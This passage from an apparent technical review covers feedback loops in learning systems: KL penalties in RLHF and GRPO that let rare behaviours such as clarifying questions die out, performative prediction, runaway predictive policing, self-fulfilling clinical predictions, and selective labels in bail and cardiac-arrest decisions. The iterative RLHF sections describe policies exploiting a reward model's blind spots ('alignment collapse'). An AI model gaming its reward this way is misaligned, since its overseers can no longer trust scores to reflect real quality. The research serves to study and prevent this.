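| Reward difference of 0.2 | 0.2 × p(1 − p) | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.0000002 |
| KL(policy ‖ start) | (v₀ − v) × p(1 − p) | 0.016 | 0.00063 | 0.000011 |
| Entropy bonus | −v × p(1 − p) | 0.045 | 0.00092 | 0.000014 |
| KL(start ‖ policy) | p₀ − p | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The direction of the KL penalty also determines how far a behaviour can fall. Che and colleagues find that under the usual penalty, the rate of answering can drop to roughly e^(−D/β), where D reflects the average score lost by answering. This floor is about 10^−13 at β = 0.01, and the policy takes time exponential in 1/β to settle there. Under the opposite KL, the floor is proportional to β. In the example where clarifying questions fell to one in nine billion, reversing the penalty at the same strength would keep them at about one in 420.

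Researchers usually call KL(policy ‖ start) the *reverse* KL and KL(start ‖ policy) the *forward* KL. Che and colleagues call KL(start ‖ policy) the "reverse" KL, so comparisons with other papers need to account for the different naming.

### What the code actually penalises

GRPO's designers intended the usual penalty, but computing it exactly over all possible answers is infeasible, so the program estimates it from sampled answers. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, pointed out that an accurate estimate of a quantity can have an inaccurate gradient. For each token (a word or word fragment), the standard GRPO code yields on average the gradient of KL(start ‖ policy), the direction that doesn't fade. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) lists the same result in its comparison of estimators.

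Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found that the outcome also depends on where the program puts the estimate. RLHF with PPO subtracts it from the reward, which gives the correct gradient of the usual penalty when the estimate is the simplest one. If developers put this simplest estimate in the quantity that training minimises, its gradient averages zero, so the penalty has no effect on average. In tests on two models with seven and eight billion parameters, this second version sometimes made training unstable. The fading proof therefore describes classic RLHF more directly than GRPO.

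GRPO's accidental advantage is smaller than it looks because the average upward pull still depends on sampling. In the two-action case, nearly all of that pull comes from updates where the policy samples the rare behaviour, which have a weight of about p₀/p. If the behaviour's probability has fallen from 5% to one in nine billion, the weight is about 450 million, but the policy will almost certainly not sample the behaviour during training, and until it does, this term provides no upward pull.

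A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a program can avoid this gap by calculating part of the penalty without sampling. Zhang and Ba describe a version of the forward KL that sums exactly over the tokens the starting model considers most likely, whether or not the policy samples them. In principle, this would raise the probability of the first word of a clarifying question even if the policy had stopped choosing it, but only at points in the text that the policy still reaches.

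### One parameter per prompt, or shared parameters

So far the policy has had a single logit. A real model faces many prompts, and the result depends on whether they share parameters.

In one example, a model may answer or abstain. Answering gains 0.5 on easy prompts, which make up 20% of the training set, and loses 0.5 on the rest. With a separate logit for each prompt, answering becomes more probable on the easy prompts and less probable on the hard ones. Che and colleagues proved that such a policy eventually makes the right choice on every prompt where the choice affects the reward, as long as the KL penalty is weak enough. The fading factor slows learning but never reverses its direction.

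If all prompts share one logit, the average gradient is p(1 − p) × (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5) = −0.3 × p(1 − p). The model therefore learns to answer less often on every prompt, including the easy ones where answering earns a reward. A more expressive model can use a signal of its own confidence to tell easy prompts from hard ones. But the gradient for learning to use that signal has the same factor p(1 − p), so the model learns this very slowly if p, the probability of answering, has already fallen close to zero.

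Che and colleagues analysed a model of this richer kind, whose confidence signal is limited to a fixed range. They proved that the model drifts towards abstaining on every prompt if answering them all would lose score on average. The range limit restricts how differently the model can treat easy and hard prompts, which delays recovery exponentially. Average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, so the training curve shows improvement during the collapse.

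In the bandit proofs, shared structure could keep a greedy learner from getting stuck, because results from one kind of request corrected its estimates for another. In policy-gradient training, shared parameters can also hurt, because losses on one kind of prompt can suppress a behaviour that works on another. Whether they help or hurt depends on what the prompts have in common. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies policies whose logits are weighted sums of each action's features, and proves that they still reach the best action, but only if the features satisfy certain conditions.

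### The distance to real transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, share nearly all their parameters across prompts and answers, so an update on one sampled answer also changes the probabilities of unsampled answers. This may revive a behaviour the model had stopped producing, or suppress one that never received a bad score. The two-action calculation includes neither effect. Che and colleagues extended their theorem to whole written answers, but only for models that keep separate parameters for the content of answers and of refusals. They list ordinary transformers as an open case.

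A behaviour also covers many possible actions. A model can ask a clarifying question in thousands of wordings, for example, and p is their combined probability. That probability may be one in a billion on one prompt and 20% on a slightly different one. Training on the second prompt could carry over to the first, but none of the proofs gives a way to predict how often this happens.

Production training also uses methods that the theorems omit. Developers commonly limit how far one update can change an answer's probability, and Che and colleagues leave such limits out of their analysis. Many also use the optimiser Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so a gradient that is small for every prompt may still produce a sizeable step. But if no sampled answer contains the lost behaviour and no other term in the training objective makes it more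 likely, rescaling only enlarges the updates from the answers the model did give.

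## Proofs about models retrained on data they have shaped

Developers can fix many kinds of error in a model by collecting fresh data and retraining. But the previous model's decisions shape the fresh data, so a retrained model can fit them perfectly while a much better model remains undiscovered.

### Stable models and good models

*Performative prediction* is prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. Their theory rests on a map D, which assigns to each model θ the data D(θ) that people would observe after deploying it. It separates two properties:

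- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model fits D(θ), its own data, better. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error after deployment, when each candidate θ′ faces its own data D(θ′).

Suppose borrowers default 10% of the time at a low interest rate and 30% of the time at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate whenever the predicted risk is above 20%. If the model predicts 30%, the bank charges the high rate and 30% of borrowers default. If it predicts 10%, the bank charges the low rate and 10% default. Both models are stable, meaning that retraining leaves them unchanged, because each correctly predicts the default rate that results from its use. The average squared error is 0.21 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so only the second is optimal. A bank that starts with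 the first model can retrain every month without discovering this, because its data only covers borrowers who were charged the high rate.

Retraining converges when deployment changes the data only mildly. Let s be the most the data can shift per unit change in the model's parameters, c the minimum curvature of the loss, and L a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if s × L / c is below 1, there is a single stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most that ratio. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the retrained prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The bank example also violates the conditions, because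 a tiny change in predicted risk around 20% abruptly changes the interest rate.

Retraining can converge without reaching the optimal model, meaning the one with the lowest prediction error. In another of their examples, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome for two groups, and the outcome moves slightly towards the prediction. In one version, the chance of a yes in the first group is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%, and the second group mirrors the first. Retraining takes the prediction for the first group from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually 75%, which equals the actual chance of a yes. The optimal model predicts 83% for that group, although only 77% of outcomes are yes, because a more extreme prediction makes outcomes more uniform and so easier to predict. The optimal model's average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model. A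 model can lower its error this way without making people's lives better.

The gap in this example is small, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that it must be whenever the curvature is high and deployment has little effect on the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable models can be far from optimal in other cases, and they develop methods that directly minimise the error after deployment. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that training on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one reaches stable models in a broader class of problems, though it doesn't make those models any better.

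The chatbot that undervalues clarifying questions is stable in this sense, because its new data fit equally well with any estimate of the value of asking that is low enough to keep it answering without asking. The convergence theorem doesn't apply, because the loss has no curvature in the direction of that estimate. Developers could add curvature with a penalty that pulls estimates towards a default value, but then the default, rather than evidence, would determine the estimated value of asking.

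### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Officers then record crimes where they patrol, and those records go back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn with balls of two colours, each colour representing a district. Each day someone draws a ball, an officer patrols the matching district, and the ball goes back. If the officer discovers a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

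If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a random value. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, including 90 to 10. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of patrols tends to 100% with certainty. By the paper's standard, patrols should be proportional to crime, so B's share should be 11/21, or 52.4%.

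If A and B start with equal numbers of balls, B gains 11 new balls for every 10 that A gains, so B's share rises above half. Officers then visit B more often, which pushes the ratio of new balls above 11 to 10. When B receives 60% of patrols, it gains 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.066 balls a day and A gains 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040, so B supplies 62% of the new balls.

The theorem describes the limit, not how long it takes to approach it. With rates this close, if each district starts with 100 recorded crimes and no record expires, it typically takes more than three trillion recorded crimes before B gets 90% of the patrols. The loop runs faster when the rates differ more. It also runs faster when old records expire, because new records then never become a negligible part of the total.

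Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with data from Oakland, California. They took the two districts with the most recorded drug crime, which had 609 and 379 past incidents. They used estimates of actual drug use to set daily rates of 3.69 and 2.82, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. The first district should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share approached 100%.

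Their correction is to discard a discovered crime with a probability equal to the share of patrols that its district receives. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in B. With A's patrol share written as a, the expected number of new balls per day is

for A: a × (crime rate in A) × (1 − a)

for B: (1 − a) × (crime rate in B) × a.

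The factor a(1 − a) is the same in both lines, so new balls arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. The method is related to inverse-probability weighting, but it discards records instead of reweighting them. In the simulations, the corrected urn approached the right split. Ensign and colleagues also filtered the inputs to PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program itself. Its predictions then fluctuated around the correct values.

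The correction needs some patrols in both districts. The urn model chooses districts at random, so even a district with few balls gets an occasional visit. If a department always sent its officers to the district with the most records, they would discover no crimes in the other district, and there would be nothing there to reweight.

Residents' reports are a second source of information, and they don't depend on where officers go. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the distortion without removing it, though the reduction can be large. If reports and discoveries get equal weight and both track true crime, their formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the 10% and 11% example, close to the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland districts, it gives the first 59.9%, compared with the correct 56.7%. These figures depend on people reporting crime at the same rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues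 note that real reporting varies by area and type of crime, so their correction may fail too.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A hospital may have trouble noticing that a prediction model is harming patients, because the usual measure of accuracy can improve as patients do worse. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues illustrate this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) with a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to use a model and treat only the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped.

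Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
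| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC measures *discrimination*, or how well a model separates patients who survive from those who die. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Deployment widened the difference between the two patient groups by harming the worse-off one, so the AUC rose. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that when a treatment harms no group, using a model to reserve it for patients with good predictions never lowers the model's discrimination after deployment. Whether deployment did harm depends on what the hospital did before, since the same rule could only have helped if the hospital had treated nobody.

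The opposite error is also possible. If a model directs treatment to high-risk patients, it may save many of them, which makes their outcomes more like those of low-risk patients and lowers the AUC. A hospital that monitors only the AUC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

*Calibration*, the match between predicted and actual rates, would reveal that something had changed in the radiotherapy example. The model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of these patients now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved more generally that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved treatment, because it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment has no effect. But the standard response to poor calibration is to update the model. The updated model would predict 20%, the hospital would keep withholding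 treatment, and the next check would show good discrimination and calibration. The updated model would be performatively stable, and its calibration would no longer reveal the change.

These proofs cover one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations of that setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. They recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers access to the model and compare patients' outcomes.

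A treatment that doctors have stopped giving can also improve without anyone learning of it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients in this group, better ECMO technology could later raise their chances of survival, but the hospital would have no records to show it. Similar concerns apply to coma after cardiac arrest, where a bleak prediction can lead doctors to withdraw life support.

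### Retraining the reward model

In *iterative RLHF*, developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and train the policy again. This should help with answers the reward model overrates, because people then get to judge them.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters, using a much larger reward model in place of human raters. The smaller reward models that trained the policy became harder to exploit from round to round, and the policy's answers improved. For most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after four.

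Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the standard method leaves out part of the problem. Write θ for the policy's parameters and φ*(θ) for the reward model that results from retraining on that policy's answers. The policy's objective J is its average score minus the KL penalty. Since φ* depends on θ, the full gradient has two terms:

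dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ).

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second is the *parameter-steering* term, which multiplies the effect of the policy's answers on the retrained reward model by the effect of that change on the policy's future score. Standard iterative RLHF drops this second term. Gauthier and colleagues say this omission causes a failure they call *alignment collapse*, in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the errors.

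In their informal explanation, the policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct that error, but by then the policy has moved to other answers it overrates.

The missing term can counteract this. Adding an answer to the training data tends to correct its future scores, so a policy that takes this into account has less reason to produce answers that are scored too high and more reason to produce answers that are scored too low. The exact term doesn't guarantee this, because correcting one answer's score can move the scores of other answers in either direction. A policy could then gain by pushing the reward model into new errors.

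The proposed remedy, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), uses a simpler quantity that considers only the answer's own score. For single answers it adds

−γ × (score − true value) × (sensitivity of the score to training)

to the reward, where γ sets the strength of the correction and the sensitivity is never negative. Overrated answers therefore always lose and underrated ones always gain. Suppose the reward model gives answering at once 0.8 when its true value is 0.6, and asking a clarifying question 0.4 when its true value is 0.7. If γ times the sensitivity equals 1, the corrected rewards are exactly 0.6 and 0.7.

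This calculation requires the true values, which developers don't know. Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested a second version that estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If retraining has just lowered a score, the score was probably too high. In their experiment, this "lookahead" estimate had the right sign for about 93% of candidate answers.

The experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, on 500 prompts. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt. The standard method selected the answer with the highest score, and FPO selected the one with the highest corrected score. The policy then trained on the selected answer, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that answer and one from a frozen copy of Llama. The frozen copy also stood in for human raters. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the trained models' answers to 817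 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences vs standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences vs lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% result depends on information that developers would lack when selecting answers, so the 54.6% result is the relevant one for practice. It is weak evidence because each method had only one training run, and the p-value of 0.029 that Gauthier and colleagues report is for a one-sided test, which corresponds to 0.057 for a two-sided one. The stand-in for human raters scored answers by how predictable the text was to it, while the final judge assessed truthfulness. All the comparisons are between trained models, so they don't show whether standard training made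 the original model worse.

Simpler changes also worked in a small simulation where Gauthier and colleagues knew the true value of every action. The standard method drifted away from the best action when the reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units. Widening the layers to 256 units largely prevented this, as did keeping all past data. But enlarging a limited store of recent data from 1 to 500 examples didn't reliably help. Wolf and colleagues likewise got their best results by training each reward model on the comparisons from every round.

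### Overrated answers and missing answers

Alignment collapse starts with overrated answers. Raters keep seeing these, so the danger is that new errors appear faster than retraining removes them. Extinguished behaviour starts with underrated answers, which raters stop seeing. FPO favours underrated answers in principle, but in the Llama experiment it could choose only among the eight answers the policy had written, so it could not favour a clarifying question if the policy had not written one.

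Keeping old data also affects the two errors differently. Old comparisons stop the reward model from forgetting corrections, which limits exploitation. They may also contain the last examples of a behaviour the policy has since dropped. But if those examples were unrepresentative, like the chatbot's ten unlucky conversations, keeping them preserves the mistake.

Repeated training can also make answers disappear that were only mildly disliked. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In the main method, an answer's new probability is its probability under a reference model multiplied by e^(w/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Here w is the answer's chance of beating an answer drawn from the policy that supplied the data, and β is again the strength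 of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

Suppose raters prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question 55% of the time, the reference model asks 5% of the time, and the penalty weight β is 0.05. One round of training lowers the rate of asking to 1.9%. If developers keep the original reference model, further rounds leave the rate at 1.9%. If they make the latest policy the new reference each time, every round divides the odds of asking by about 2.7, and after ten rounds the policy asks about once in 420,000 requests. The penalty doesn't prevent this decline because it measures only the distance from the previous round's policy.

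Chen and colleagues proved that such loops can collapse onto a few answers when raters' preferences follow a consistent order, and can oscillate forever when preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). They also identified settings that guarantee convergence. Wolf and colleagues warn of a related risk in iterative RLHF, where a policy that continues from the previous round may have too little variety left to improve and may be unable to unlearn what it picked up earlier. Restarting each round from the original model was more robust in their experiments, though it limited how far training could go.

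The two failures can therefore make each other worse, although neither Wolf's experiments nor Gauthier's tracked a particular good behaviour as it became rare. Probabilities sum to one, so a policy that shifts towards an overrated answer produces everything else less often, including good answers. Losing those good answers can then make the overrated one harder to correct. A comparison only records which of two answers is better, so if both answers guess what the user meant, raters can't indicate that a clarifying question would have been better. In Wolf and colleagues' design, both answers in every comparison came from the latest policy. Gauthier and colleagues took one of the two from a frozen model, so raters could still see clarifying questions after the policy had stopped producing them, provided the frozen model produced them.

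## Observed decisions: judges and hospitals that decide differently

A court can't both jail and release the same defendant to see whether jail was necessary, and hospitals don't choose at random whose life support to stop so they can find out who would have woken up. Researchers looking for mistaken refusals in these settings have to use past decisions, which help because people decide similar cases differently. When one judge releases a kind of defendant whom another jails, the first judge's cases include outcomes that are missing from the second's.

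In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Only released defendants can miss a court date, so the court records have selective labels. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides?* (2025), an article about algorithms in bail decisions, suggests that judges and lenders may become too harsh because only their lenient mistakes are discovered.

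Court records can also mislead an algorithm trained on them, because judges notice things that the records omit. Suppose that half the defendants with a certain record have family in the courtroom. If released, 10% of these would miss court, compared with 40% of the others, and judges release only the ones with family. The data then show a 10% risk for this record, but if an algorithm released everyone who had it, 25% would miss court. If developers keep retraining on such data, as in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), each model also determines whose outcomes the next one learns from.

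### Starting from the most lenient judge

In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed *contraction*, a way to test an algorithm without guessing any missing outcomes. The method requires judges who receive comparable cases but differ in how many people they release.

Suppose three judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, the middle judge 800 and the strict judge 700.

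1. Take the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known.
2. Have the algorithm rank them by predicted risk, using only the facts on file.
3. "Jail" the riskiest 100 on paper, which leaves 800 released, the same number as the middle judge.
4. Count how many of those 800 really missed court, and compare this with the middle judge's count.
5. Jail another 100 on paper and compare with the strict judge.

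| Defendants released, out of 1,000 | Missed court under the human judge | Missed court under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 180 | (starting point) |
| 800 | 144 | 125 |
| 700 | 112 | 85 |

In this example, the algorithm does better at both release rates. The middle judge jails 100 more people than the lenient judge and prevents 36 missed court dates. If 36 of the 60 defendants the algorithm ranked as riskiest missed court, it could have prevented as many by jailing only those 60.

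Every number in the right-hand column is a count of observed outcomes, because the lenient judge released everyone whom the algorithm still releases. But contraction tests the lenient judge and the algorithm together, since the 100 people whom the judge jailed stay in jail even if the algorithm would have released half of them. The method also can't assess release rates above 90%, and its estimates get noisy if the most lenient judge heard few cases.

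Contraction therefore shows whom to jail next. For a learner that has wrongly given up on a good option, it matters more whom to release, but the lenient judge's 100 jailed defendants provide no data on that.

### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to about 758,000 New York City defendants. Judges there were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the algorithm predicted the same thing.

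The judges' lenient mistakes were easy to find. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court. In the contraction test, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates as much as the stricter judges did while jailing only 48% as many additional people. If it jailed as many additional people as they did, the reduction was 76% larger.

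The study's better-known results come from simulations in which the algorithm chose whom to jail. It could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. Both simulations release some people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. The second simulation depends more heavily on these estimates because its whole benefit comes from releasing such people. The evidence that judges released the wrong people is therefore stronger than the evidence that they jailed the wrong people, a mistake that stays hidden because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

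### Estimating outcomes that nobody recorded

Differences between judges can also provide some information about jailed defendants. In the example above, the share of released defendants who miss court is 16% for the strict judge, 18% for the middle judge and 20% for the lenient one. The share rises by two points for each additional 100 defendants released, so extending the trend in a straight line gives 22% for a judge who released all 1,000. That would be 220 missed dates, 40 more than the lenient judge's 180, so about 40 of the 100 people the lenient judge jailed would have missed court.

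This gives an average for the jailed group, not a prediction for any one person in it. It also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judge, where there are no data to check it.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the nearly random assignment of New York's bail judges to correct for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. They studied racial discrimination, which they define as treating white and Black defendants differently when their potential for misconduct is the same. An algorithm trained only on released defendants can discriminate in this way if the facts it relies on differ systematically between the two groups. The corrected algorithms removed the disparity and predicted misconduct more accurately.

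Comparisons between judges can mislead if the judges differ in skill as well as strictness. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) illustrates this with judges who decide whether people are liable for negligence. Each judge hears 600 cases against negligent people and 400 against careful people. The most accurate judge finds 570 negligent people and 20 careful people liable, and the least accurate finds 330 and 180. Their totals are 590 and 510, so the most accurate judge looks slightly stricter, but that judge catches 240 more negligent people and wrongly blames 160 fewer careful ones. Anyone who fitted a line through the totals would mistake the effects of skill for effects of strictness. Contraction is less vulnerable to this error because it compares actual results at equal release rates, regardless of why the judges differ.

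*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, proposes trials that randomly decide whether a human decision-maker sees an algorithm's advice. The human still makes every decision. D'Amour explains that such a trial can measure how much the advice changes the accuracy of human decisions, despite the missing outcomes. Nobody knows how many jailed defendants would have missed court if released, but random assignment makes the total number of people who would miss court the same, on average, in both groups, so the unknown number cancels out when the groups are compared.

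The trial can only put limits on the outcomes of an algorithm deciding alone. Suppose the algorithm would release 600 of every 1,000 defendants. Judges without advice release 450 of those 600, of whom 350 return to court and 100 don't. Judges with advice release 420, of whom 400 return and 20 don't. Since the two groups of defendants are comparable, combining the results shows that at least 400 of the 600 would return and at least 100 wouldn't, which leaves 100 outcomes unknown. Contraction uses only the most lenient decision-maker, here the judges without advice, so it would leave 150 unknown.

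### When every expert agrees

All of these methods work best for kinds of defendants that at least one judge has released. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that there are often kinds of defendants that no judge has released. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so the records may contain no outcomes for such defendants.

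Inverse-probability weighting, the standard correction for uneven data, fails for the kinds of defendants judges never release, because they have no outcomes to weight. More data from the same judges won't help, and a better algorithm can only extrapolate from other kinds of defendants. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers by assuming that the recorded facts account for who was released and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. When judges act on unrecorded information, it gives only a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of counting errors.

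De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' agreement as training data. They first train a model to predict the human decision, which is possible because decisions, unlike outcomes, are recorded for everyone. Where the predicted chance of a favourable decision is below a small threshold, such as 5%, they treat the experts' prediction as the true outcome and add it to the training data. For everyone else they use real outcomes, reweighted in the usual way.

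They tried this on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first call about each of 47,305 children. Call workers chose which reports to investigate, and the outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years. On the real data, adding the workers' judgements made little difference, probably because there were few calls that workers were almost certain to dismiss. They then altered the data so that workers dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated calls now did badly on the dismissed ones, and adding the judgements fixed this. Testing the model only on investigated calls would not have revealed the problem.

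Altering the data this way assumes that the experts are right. If they agree because they share a misconception, the procedure records it in the training data as fact. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave this case to future work. Their comparison does offer a warning sign, since a model trained on outcomes may rate a case as risky when every expert would dismiss it. Either the model or the experts must then be wrong, but the data can't show which.

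### Known totals

Facts from outside the records can help where experts agree. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studied breast cancer in 54,746 British women aged 45 or younger. Over ten years, 51% of them had a mammogram, and about 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The other women's outcomes were mostly unknown, but based on national statistics, about 2% of all the women would be expected to develop breast cancer in that time. For the overall risk to be 2%, the untested women's risk must average about 1%.

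Without the national figure, the model inferred that cancer risk rises with age and then falls, which contradicts decades of medical evidence. Britain doesn't routinely invite women under 50 for screening, so the younger women who had mammograms were unusually likely to have cancer. With the figure included, the model learned that risk keeps rising with age. Some untested women came back for a later visit, which allowed a partial check of the model's predictions. Of these women, 4.1% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had cancer, compared with 1.6% of those in the lowest fifth.

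A known total limits how wrong the model can be about the untested group as a whole. How the model divides that risk among individual women still depends on its other assumptions, including the assumption that some traits, such as height, affect testing only through their effect on risk. Cancer totals also partly reflect who gets tested, because the statistics count diagnosed cancers. No such statistic exists for bail, because no city releases everyone.

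### Coma after cardiac arrest

Many patients whose hearts restart after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors try to predict whether they will wake up. If the predicted outcome is poor enough, doctors and families often withdraw life support, and the patient almost always dies. The death then seems to confirm the prediction, as in the self-fulfilling loop from the previous section. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) treats these patients' potential for recovery as an unknown label. According to the summary of that work in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), different plausible ways of handling the unknown labels in training can lead to materially different predictions.

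Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, show how large the gap is. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American hospital between 2010 and 2022, 26% regained consciousness and survived to leave hospital. Another 14% had a clearly poor outcome, such as brain death. The remaining 1,431 patients, or 60%, died either after doctors withdrew life support or from organ failure or another arrest. Elmer and colleagues included the 564 deaths in the second group because doctors may have held back treatment from these patients too. The records alone can't narrow the true rate of good outcomes beyond a range of 26%, if all 1,431 would have died anyway, to 86%, if all could have recovered.

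The timing gives some reason for concern, because half of the withdrawals of life support for a poor neurological prognosis happened within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took longer than 91 hours to wake up.

To narrow the range, the researchers asked 38 specialists from several countries to review the 1,431 cases. At least three specialists reviewed each case, with the original brain scans and recordings, and independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

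| Threshold | All experts below it | Experts split | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of recovery | 36.2% of cases | 47.9% | 15.9% |
| 5% | 69.0% | 26.1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 85.8% | 12.9% | 1.3% |

Elmer and colleagues emphasise that in 64% of cases at least one expert saw a chance of 1% or more. This is a weak criterion because one optimistic expert is enough to meet it, and the median estimate was below 1%. The experts agreed on a 10% chance in only 18 cases. Still, a small chance across many patients can add up to deaths, and for nearly half of the patients the experts disagreed on whether the chance even reached 1%.

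It is hard to know how much to trust these estimates. The researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, and the experts recognised them well, never putting their chance of recovery below 25%. But patients who recover may look different from those whose doctors withdrew treatment. The experts also knew that the 1,431 patients had died. More importantly, they had trained in hospitals where patients with a bad prognosis die after withdrawal, so the bias under study may have shaped their own judgement.

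### Hospitals that keep treating

Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, used real outcomes instead. Doctors in South Korea and parts of Italy rarely or never withdraw life support. The researchers took 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn it for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after the arrest, and looked for similar patients among 975 Koreans and 245 Italians who had stayed on treatment.

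To find them, they used facts such as age, the time until the heart restarted and whether anyone saw the collapse to estimate each patient's chance of having life support withdrawn. They paired patients with similar chances and the same number of unfavourable signs, which include a missing brain response to nerve stimulation and certain kinds of damage on a scan. Under European guidelines, a poor outcome is likely when a patient has at least two of these signs. A good outcome meant independence in basic daily activities after six months, which is stricter than Elmer's definition.

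| Matched patients | Good outcome, life support withdrawn | Good outcome, treatment continued | Survived but dependent, withdrawn | Survived but dependent, continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, Korea | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 | 0 | 20 (15%) |
| Two or more signs, Italy | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 0 | 17 (25%) |
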